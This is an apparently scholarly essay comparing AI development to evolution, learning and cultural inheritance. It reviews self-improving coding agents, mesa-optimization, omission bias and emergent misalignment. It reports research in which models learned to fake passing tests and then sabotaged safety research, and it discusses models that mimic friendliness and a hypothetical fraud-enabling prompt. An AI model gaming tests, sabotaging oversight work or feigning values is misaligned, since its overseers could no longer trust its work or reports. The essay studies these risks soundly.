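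An agent, as AI developers use the word, is a language model inside a program that gives it instructions, tools and often a memory, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. People can copy an agent in moments, but selection requires variation, and identical copies have none. According to Boudry and Friederich, most computer viruses also lack this variation. The conditions for selection are met once agents differ, because people have edited their programs or their memories have diverged, and people copy the ones that did well. The model usually stays the same, so only the program and the memory evolve.

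Prompts, the written instructions people give a model, probably meet the conditions most easily. People reword them and pass on the ones that work, and a copied prompt keeps its wording. A prompt that tricks assistants into writing the pensioners' letter could spread among swindlers while developers select models that refuse to write it. Someone who looked only at the models would conclude that selection was making this kind of fraud harder.

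### Selection and redesign in the Price equation

Even where all three conditions hold, selection may not determine how a population changes. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates its contribution from everything else. Let z be an individual's score for some trait, w the number of copies it leaves, and d the average amount by which the copies' scores differ from its own. If W is the average of w, then

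change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Here the covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if individuals with higher scores tend to leave more copies, so this term measures selection. The transmission term, E(w × d), is the average of w × d over the original individuals. It covers whatever makes copies differ from their originals, including mutation, learning and redesign.

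Suppose three assistants have scores (z) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for deference, or readiness to do as they are told. The average score is 0.5. Companies make one copy of the least deferential assistant, two of the middle one and three of the most deferential, so the average number of copies (w) is 2. The average of w × z is (0.2 + 1.0 + 2.4)/3 = 1.2, so the covariance is 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing by 2 gives a selection term of 0.1. If the copies are exact, d is zero and the average score of the six copies is 0.6.

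Suppose designers retrain all six copies and lower each score by 0.15, perhaps because users found them too eager to please. The transmission term is −0.15, and the average ends at 0.45, lower than it started. The population became less deferential even though selection favoured deference as strongly as before. The effect also depends on which copies the designers retrain, because the transmission term gives more weight to originals that left more copies. If they retrained only the three copies of the most deferential assistant, the term would be −0.075 and the average would end at 0.525.

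In genetic evolution the transmission term is often small, because mutations are rare and seldom push a trait consistently in one direction. This is partly why biologists can often predict from what selection favours which traits will spread. AI developers, however, can change every copy of a system at once in the same direction. A forecast of AI systems' character that considers only which systems people copy may therefore leave out the larger of the two terms. This applies to hopeful forecasts too, since customers could reward honest assistants for years while a new training method made all of them less honest.

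The Price equation also doesn't identify causes. It holds for any set of originals and copies, so the selection term would still be 0.1 if the companies had chosen the assistants that were cheapest to run and these happened to be the most deferential. In that case, cheaper chips could end deference's advantage even if nobody's view of deference changed. To predict what will happen next, we need to know why the successful variants succeeded.

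### Darwinian space

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith asks how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection, rather than whether it passes a minimal test. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that populations can have to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still be far from the clearest cases.

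One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Copying must be accurate enough to preserve what works, but if it were perfect and variation had no other source, evolution would stop. Another dimension is how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, small changes usually make small differences to a variant's success, so a population can improve step by step. In a rugged one, a small change can be disastrous. Small changes to a language model's parameters usually have small effects, but one misplaced character in an agent's program can stop it from running at all.

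Godfrey-Smith also considers whether some parts of an organism specialise in reproduction. In humans only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so nothing the shopkeeper learned about honesty reaches her children through her genes. AI systems have no such division. Developers can pass on habits acquired in use by copying an agent's memory or by training the next model on conversations with the last one. A further dimension is how far a variant's success depends on its own characteristics. An assistant may spread because it gives good advice, or because it comes installed on a popular phone.

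The table compares ancestral humans with a family of language models, meaning the related versions that one developer produces.

| | Ancestral humans | A family of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Very high for DNA, at most about one error in ten billion base pairs after repair; but each child gets only half of each parent's genes | Practically perfect when someone copies a file; nil for parameters when a developer trains the next version from scratch |
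| Source and size of variation | Mutation and recombination, mostly in small steps and without regard to what would be useful | Chance differences in training, and deliberate changes of any size up to a complete redesign |
| Vertical and horizontal transmission | Genes come from two parents; customs also come from peers and unrelated elders | Parameters come from the parent model in fine-tuning; methods, data and code also come from rivals |
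| Generation time | Roughly 25 to 30 years | Minutes to copy, often days to fine-tune, usually months between major releases |
| Dependence of success on intrinsic traits | Considerable, though accident and disease also play a large part | Partial; price, marketing and the developer's access to customers matter too |

Boudry and Friederich quote an error rate for DNA copying of about one in 100,000 before the cell's proofreading and repair. Digital copying also has errors, and even cosmic rays can cause them, but they are an unlikely source of useful variation when designers can rewrite what they want to change. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear which source of variation he expects to matter, or whether the changes will be small or large.

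They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" as companies borrow from one another and lines of descent become tangled. This is a little too strong, since bacteria exchange genes across lineages and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing separates the success of a trait from the success of the systems that have it. For example, a small company might invent a way of training assistants to admit uncertainty and then go bankrupt, while all its rivals adopt the method.

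Humans are also less typical of Darwinian evolution than their genes suggest. The rule that merchants must not cheat strangers passed between neighbours and trading partners as well as from parents to children, and people sometimes changed it deliberately because someone had argued that they should. The rule varied and spread more like a training method than like a gene. So although a family of language models is far from the clearest cases of natural selection, it may still have something in common with the cultural part of morality's history. But the people who developed those customs could already feel guilt and care what others thought of them. Those capacities help explain the customs, and they have no obvious counterpart in how developers borrow methods and retrain models.

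### Programs that rewrite themselves

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to evolving literally. It adapts Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the newer system replaces proof with testing.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate language model reads a record of one of the parent's failures, including the hidden tests for the task, and suggests a general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The new agent first attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system adds it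 to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The system chooses parents by a formula. If a is the fraction of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

A childless agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. This deliberate handicap makes the system try neglected lines of descent. Natural selection has no such rule, and a variant that leaves many offspring becomes more common.

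A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, the agents' best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same while the code around it improved. For example, the agents gained finer editing tools and began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

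Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what they contributed. Without an archive, when each new agent replaced the last, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. It reached 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits, and 39.7% when the system always chose the best agent as the parent. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, which suggests that keeping poor performers was worthwhile.

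They infer that the improvements work with other language models too, but the evidence for this is uneven. When they ran the agents evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score was 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. On Polyglot, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Some of the changes that evolved on Polyglot may have suited one model in particular.

The agents' code varies, offspring inherit nearly all of it, and better agents reproduce more often, so Lewontin's conditions hold within a single population. In other respects the system is far from the clearest cases of natural selection. A model proposes each change after analyzing a failure, and admitted agents are never removed. People wrote the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents can't alter either. The fitness landscape also seems rugged, because only 51.3% of the new agents in the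 SWE-bench run could still edit code.

We can learn little about moral character from these results, because the score measures only programming. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out safety, the process could amplify unwanted behaviour over many generations. The agents' basic dispositions, including whether they would write the pensioners' letter, presumably came mostly from the language model, which didn't evolve. But the surrounding program includes prompts, which could change how the model behaves.

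### What later systems changed

Several later systems changed how agents inherit and vary. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) attributes to Wang and colleagues, estimates an agent's potential from the performance of its clade (the agent and all its descendants). Dairy farmers similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from other lineages. An agent that has failed a task can study a record of another agent's successful attempt and adapt the useful behaviour to its own code. It can also compare its own attempts at two tasks to look for a shared weakness. With the same small language model throughout, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The final score isn't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because the starting agent was much better.

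Despite the system's name, its inheritance isn't Mendelian, because its agents look for whatever would help, whereas Mendel's peas received their parents' hereditary factors whether or not these were useful. Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which an agent has L components, d of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if all k of the components it needs are sound. The chance of success is then ((L − d)/L)^k. With 20 components, 4 faulty ones and 3 needed per task, it is 0.8³, or about 51%. One failure shows only that at least one of the three components needed is faulty. If the same fault caused two failures, it must be in a component that both tasks need, which leaves fewer components to check. But the model assumes that repairing one component never makes another repair harmful, which is often untrue of real programs.

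In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), Weng and colleagues go further and treat a group of agents as the unit of evolution. Members share what they have learned, and better agents can guide the repair of faulty ones. Weng and colleagues report that this gave much better results than evolving the same number of agents individually. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses these systems alongside Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a problem, a process that is hard to distinguish from learning on the job.

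The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, handwritten procedure for suggesting improvements, which suited only programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. The new system's test score for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 0.710, although part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. Its test score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original system scored 0 on both tasks. A version of the original that people had adapted by hand to each task scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its differences from the new system were not statistically significant.

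In the main experiments, people still fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Most of these changes make the systems less like the clearest cases of natural selection. Agents copy from unrelated agents, share experience in groups and use more information to choose their modifications. Stronger language models account for some of the better scores, so these changes can't explain all of the improvement. Still, engineers who borrow ideas from Darwin seem to have little reason to keep the features that make biological evolution slow. If AI development as a whole follows the same course, arguments that assume slow, undirected evolution will apply to it less and less.

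### What is the unit of selection?

Biologists disagree about whether selection acts mainly on genes, organisms or groups, and their answers affect which traits they expect selection to produce. A worker ant's self-sacrifice, for instance, makes sense only in light of its effects on the colony or on the genes the ant shares with the queen.

In *The Resource Frame* (2025, revised January 2026), Eric Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He thinks that people who expect AI systems to want to survive have mistaken the unit of selection. Developers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about. An organism has to stay alive to pass on its genes, so its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. A language model doesn't have to do anything to persist,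 because people store it, copy it and run it when they need it.

It may be unclear which system is supposed to survive. Drexler notes that one application may call on dozens of models for short tasks, with no lasting entity in charge. A fleet of robots can share what each one learns, so the knowledge persists even if no individual robot does. He also argues that failed organisms contribute nothing to later generations, whereas an unsuccessful intermediate stage in training still provides information about how to change the system next.

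He doesn't conclude that AI systems are harmless or can't pursue goals. They learn from text by and about people who value their lives, and may imitate those people. He thinks such learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an organism's basic drives. He worries most that selection will favour systems that please people in ways that harm them.

The objection works well against anyone who infers a survival instinct merely from the fact that developers select. But whole systems do sometimes face selection. Companies release one model and withdraw another, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can no longer edit code, so it selects for the ability to reproduce. Still, an agent in its archive can't improve its chances by wanting to be copied. Selection would favour that desire only if it affected which agents people or other programs copied.

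Selection could happen without anyone intending it. If users become attached to a particularly affectionate assistant and protest when the company plans to withdraw it, the company might keep it and make its next assistant affectionate too. The whole system's survival would then have depended on its behaviour, and a trait that helped it survive would have spread, even if the assistant didn't care whether it survived.

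AI development also looks more like cultural change than like genetic evolution in how failures affect what comes later. When someone dies after eating a poisonous mushroom, the neighbours learn something, and a community can learn from a disastrous custom. A failed stage of training can likewise inform later ones.

In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed a much larger unit of selection. They raised the speculative possibility that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the two together, as a composite individual. The mitochondria that release energy in our cells went through a similar change. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they now reproduce only within cells.

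Lewontin's conditions for selection are that members of a population vary, differ in fitness and pass on their differences. Pairs of a family and its AI assistant could meet these conditions. Suppose each family of shopkeepers has its own assistant, which has adapted to the family over many years, and the children inherit it along with the shop. If some pairs prosper and have more children who keep similar assistants, selection could favour an assistant for what it contributes to the family.

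At present, however, millions of people use the same few assistants, so the assistants vary much less than the people do. If the same assistant advises every shop in the street, competition among the shops can't favour a more honest assistant, however much the shopkeepers would benefit from honesty. Assistants also spread differently from mitochondria, which normally pass from mother to child and so leave descendants only if the mother does. A child usually doesn't inherit a parent's assistant, and a company can sell copies of it to any family, whether or not its current users have children.

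## Whether training an AI system resembles evolution, learning or copying

Selection between models explains some traits of AI systems, because developers keep some versions and drop others. But when an assistant declines to write the pensioners' letter, the cause is mostly changes within a single model during training, and it is much less clear what those changes resemble. Writers have compared training to the evolution of a species, to one person's learning and to the passing on of a culture. These comparisons lead to different expectations about a model's moral dispositions.

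### How gradient descent changes a model

Developers adjust a model's parameters with an algorithm called gradient descent. It needs a "loss", a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. In pretraining, the loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows as p falls. The algorithm works out, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

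new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

Here θ is one parameter and η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this with new batches, many thousands of times.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and can only refuse a request or comply. It refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so if θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. If the example to imitate is a refusal, the loss is −ln p and its slope with respect to θ is −(1 − p), or −0.5. With a learning rate of η = 0.4, the first step raises θ to 0.2 and p to about 0.55. The next step is slightly smaller because the model is already more likely to refuse, and it raises p to about 0.59.

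Selection can change a population by the same amount. If half the members always refuse, half always comply, and refusers leave 22% more copies than compliers, about 55% of the next generation will refuse. But no individual member becomes more inclined to refuse, whereas the toy model did, without being copied.

Evolution and gradient descent also differ in where changes come from. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the algorithm tweaks numbers "by trial and error". This describes mutation better than gradient descent, which calculates a useful direction for every parameter before it changes any of them. Another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, is more exact, and notes that both processes blindly adjust something internal until the outward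 behaviour is right.

Some training methods use a population of models. In evolution strategies, developers make many randomly altered copies of a model, score them, and shift the model's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned this way behave differently from those fine-tuned by more usual methods, so the choice of method can matter even when developers want the same result.

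Fine-tuning by reward resembles selection among a model's answers. In a simple version, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm makes those that score above average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes four replies to the request for the pensioners' letter, and only one declines. The scorer gives that reply 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the refusal more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the other replies less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all four replies had complied, their scores would have been equal, so every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Reward can therefore strengthen a refusal only if the model already refuses sometimes, and how it answers at first depends mostly on pretraining.

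### Training as evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of the comparison with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap was designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't look for ways to do so. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some objective. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, and it might produce a model that is one too. The model's objective could then differ from the one its developers trained it on.

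Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours whatever increases genetic fitness, but people don't usually care how common their genes are, and many choose not to have children. They also imagine an agent that learns to reach the door of a maze when every door in training happens to be red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that had learned to go to red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place.

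A model that learned to refuse to help with fraud could have a similar problem. It might have acquired a concern for the victims, a habit of avoiding text that looks like a scam, or an interest in whatever graders approve of. All three produce the same behavior as long as fraudulent requests look like scams and someone is grading the responses.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison more pessimistically. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they offer it as a warning against the intuition that we will get friendly AI if we keep selecting for friendly responses. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they say that the developers' role is like that of natural selection, not that of an engineer. They think a superintelligent system could well end up with a mix of badly aimed goals. On this view, an assistant's good conduct today is weak evidence of what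 it would do in very different circumstances.

The human case shows that a process that favours one thing can produce a creature that wants something else, but not how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison only "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One reason humans didn't come to value genetic fitness is that our ancestors had no concept of a gene. None of them could want to spread their genes, so selection couldn't favour that desire. Pretraining, by contrast, exposes a language model to the idea of honesty countless times before fine-tuning begins. But it also exposes the model to the idea of telling examiners what they want to hear, and reward may strengthen that instead.

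Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that because everyone learns afresh from birth, ancestral and modern humans are more like two models trained separately on different data than one model moved to a new environment. If so, people's use of contraception doesn't show that a trained mind will go wrong when its surroundings change. This is mostly right, although people also inherit some tastes, such as a taste for sugar, that evolved when sugar was scarce and serve them badly where it is plentiful.

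### Training as learning, and the size of the genome

Pope's objection suggests a different comparison, which Steven Byrnes sets out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write to train a system corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model corresponds to the way an adult thinks. Byrnes was predicting how people will build AI with general intelligence, while Pope applies similar reasoning to values. Byrnes expected serious difficulties in giving such AI the right goals whichever comparison holds.

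The size of the genome is part of the case for this comparison. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, so at two bits per base it holds 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Storing a single bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times what the genome holds. Genes therefore can't specify an adult's values connection by connection, though they can specify a way of learning and some things that feel good or bad. The rest has to come from experience. (This doesn't settle the dispute about innate moral principles, since the genome still has room for a short one.) Training has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

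If training is like learning, a model's dispositions should be closely related to what training rewarded. People who grew up with dogs they loved, for example, seldom want a world without dogs. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed a family member. By the same reasoning, a model that was rewarded for being honest might come to value something close to honesty, and keep to it even when dishonesty would earn more reward.

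Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the size of the genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that our ancestors did better if they seemed honest and friendly, but that a handful of genes couldn't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes for real friendliness were a simpler way to produce people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so the simpler solution is less necessary. A model could learn to say what an honest person would say in each kind of conversation without caring about honesty.

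Both sides therefore accept the same figure but disagree about what it implies, which depends largely on how gradient descent generalises. If it mostly stores separate habits, honesty in a million conversations may be little evidence of honesty in the next unusual one. But if a little training in one area changes conduct everywhere, gradient descent also finds simple, general solutions, for better or worse. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it has some bias towards such solutions.

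The comparison with learning also has weaknesses. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, and that pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever reads. People also keep learning all their lives, while a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. Learning alone doesn't lead to human values. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not grown up with human morals, presumably because different things matter to them. For an AI system, developers have to decide what counts as rewarding, and they may decide badly.

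### Pretraining as cultural inheritance

Neither comparison is much help in understanding what is in the training text. In Pope's account of human history, our species is distinctive because each generation passes on part of what it has learned, giving the next generation better "training data". He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. These figures are rough guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

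Language models learn from much the same cultural inheritance as people do. The shopkeeper learned from others that merchants mustn't cheat strangers. Similarly, when an assistant writes that it is wrong to cheat the elderly, it may be repeating what was in the novels, court reports and advice columns it was trained on. Its moral similarity to us would then be mostly homology, or similarity through shared descent, because both it and we would have got the view from earlier people.

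But a model learns from swindlers' letters as well as advice columns. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say, and they think a model can likewise imitate friendliness without being friendly. This is a fair warning about a model's motives. It also suggests, about conduct, that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of characters and fine-tuning makes some of them much more likely to appear than others.

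| Comparison | Counterpart of the model | What its moral dispositions should depend on | What would count against the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | An organism | Whatever happened to go with high scores in training | Conduct that stays close to the training target in unfamiliar situations |
| Learning | An adult | What training rewarded or demonstrated | Broad changes in character that training never rewarded |
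| Cultural inheritance | A member of a culture | Human text, including its mistakes | Human mistakes that appear only after fine-tuning |

Shared mistakes are especially useful for detecting copying. Two scribes who both spell a word correctly may have worked independently, but if both leave out the same line, one probably copied the other or both copied the same manuscript. Similarly, an assistant's condemnation of fraud is little evidence of where that judgment came from, but a moral error that humans also make could be better evidence.

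### The preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is a well-documented candidate for such an error. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested language models for this bias in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about the common good to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In the other problems, they more often recommended the altruistic choice.

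A second experiment, with 474 people, used several logically equivalent wordings of each dilemma. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The human participants had no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and her colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". The pretrained version had neither bias, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments. Centaur was fine-tuned too, so fine-tuning in general can't be the cause. Cheung and her colleagues attribute the biases to the attempt to make models behave as companies and users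 think a chatbot should.

This counts against the idea that models copied the bias from human writing, because the pretrained model should then have had it already. The bias looks more like a case of convergence, in which similar pressures produced it separately in people and in models. People blame those who act more than those who stand by, and a company probably gets more complaints when its assistant recommends something drastic than when it recommends leaving things alone. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and pretrained models tend to answer questions erratically, which could hide a bias that fine-tuning then made visible.

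*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by exchanging fine-tuning data between models. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, running each combination three times with different random settings. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, from −1 to 1 for each bias. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Tests on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned supported the result.

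Fine-tuning still had large effects. One of the biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a measure of this bias for valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves latent tendencies, which fine-tuning brings out or alters. That would reconcile their result with Cheung's, because Llama's chatbot training could have triggered a bias that pretraining had made easy to trigger. However, most of the 32 biases have little to do with morality. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so a lasting difference between them needn't come from human text.

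More recent evidence suggests that omission bias isn't a fixed feature of language models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one version of a typical dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked to. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone stops him. Answering "no" to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?" means preferring inaction whatever happens to the deer. Gemma-3-12B gave such pairs of answers in 55.0% of the dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini in 45.0%, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.0% and Gemini-2.0-flash in 6.3%. Within each family, the larger model gave fewer such pairs. Gemini more often had the reverse bias, choosing to act in both versions in 22.7% of cases.

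These rates are partly a result of how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. They started with 657 usable ones and kept those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. On dilemmas picked at random from the full set, the average rate was about 17% instead of 30%. A more serious problem is that inaction always corresponds to "no" in their design, so a model that simply tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Cheung and her colleagues found that many models have this tendency. Inaction also always leaves events to take their course, so the design doesn't separate omission bias from a preference for the status quo. *CogBias* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish the two.

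Such problems affect much of the research on models' moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when they only relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about how well models' moral judgements match people's do not hold up. An answer that depends on such a label hardly reflects a moral disposition, whether evolved, learned or copied.

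### Narrow training and broad character

Researchers can also find out where a disposition comes from by changing one thing in training and seeing what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Yet the resulting model's answers to open questions on other subjects sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with almost none of the original model's. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

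One of their control experiments used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code itself can't have been responsible. The misbehaviour seems to have depended on what writing such code would imply about the writer, which a model could learn only from human text.

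Others have since produced the effect in several ways. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Researchers could cause it even with a "rank-1 adapter", a small add-on that can adjust part of a model in only one direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered the score on a separate test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

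These results make it hard to believe that gradient descent only stores separate habits, as the more pessimistic reading of the genome argument suggests it might. A small amount of training changed how the models behaved on matters the training didn't cover. People seem to learn in a similar way when getting used to small frauds at work makes them less scrupulous at home. But the fine-tuning never rewarded the models for praising tyranny, so we have to look at what they had learned before it to explain why training on bad code led to that in particular.

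Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some direct signs of this. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions. From this activity they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. This worked with activity from both the pretrained model and the finished assistant. They also varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong examples. Other researchers have had more success by adding a penalty for changing the rest of the model's behaviour during fine-tuning. The broad change is therefore avoidable, although gradient descent seems to reach it most easily.

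Reward can have the same effect as bad examples. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a model that had learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that all tests had passed. They had then trained it by reward on real programming tasks where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways that were not rewarded. When asked to work on the code for a research project on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

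MacDiarmid and colleagues' most effective remedy was to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The reward and the rewarded conduct were the same as before, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The added line changed what cheating implied about whoever did it, as with the class on computer security. In human writing, people who cheat against the rules tend to be bad in other ways too, but people who bluff at poker, which the rules allow, needn't be.

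The comparison with evolution leads us to expect that models will acquire dispositions their developers didn't intend, and they did. But it gives no reason to expect that a model rewarded for cheating at programming would also commit sabotage, or that one sentence giving it permission to cheat would prevent most of the sabotage. Cultural inheritance explains both results fairly well. The account that fits the evidence best is that human text supplies the characters and the connections between their traits, while fine-tuning strengthens some of them, much as learning strengthens habits.

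Another remedy, "activation steering", is applied after training. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait, such as honesty, and add it while the model is writing. In the Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data, two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its level before the harmful fine-tuning. But they reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so evidently no single setting controls both honesty and general good conduct. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can also make a model broadly misaligned.

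### How to tell copying from reward

Suppose an assistant declines to write the pensioners' letter, and we want to know whether it copied this response from human text or acquired it through reward. The answer matters partly because, if the assistant copied the response, its agreement with us is only weak evidence that we are right.

To test whether the pretrained model already refuses that request, developers would first have to teach it to answer questions without teaching it what to approve of. Otherwise, it may continue the request with a second one, as if the text were a list. Centaur comes close to such a model, because its fine-tuning used people's choices in experiments rather than anyone's idea of a good assistant.

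Invented norms would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could make up a rule that no society has, such as that it is wrong to thank someone twice for the same favour, and use four copies of a small model. They would train the first copy on stories and essays by people who take the rule for granted, reward the second for following it, do both with the third and do neither with the fourth. They would then test all four on situations that the rewards had never covered, such as whether a character in a novel deserves blame for sending a second thank-you note. If training on the texts is enough to produce moral judgement, the first copy should blame the character. If the second copy follows the rule but does not judge the note wrong, reward has given it a habit without the related judgements that usually accompany a moral view.

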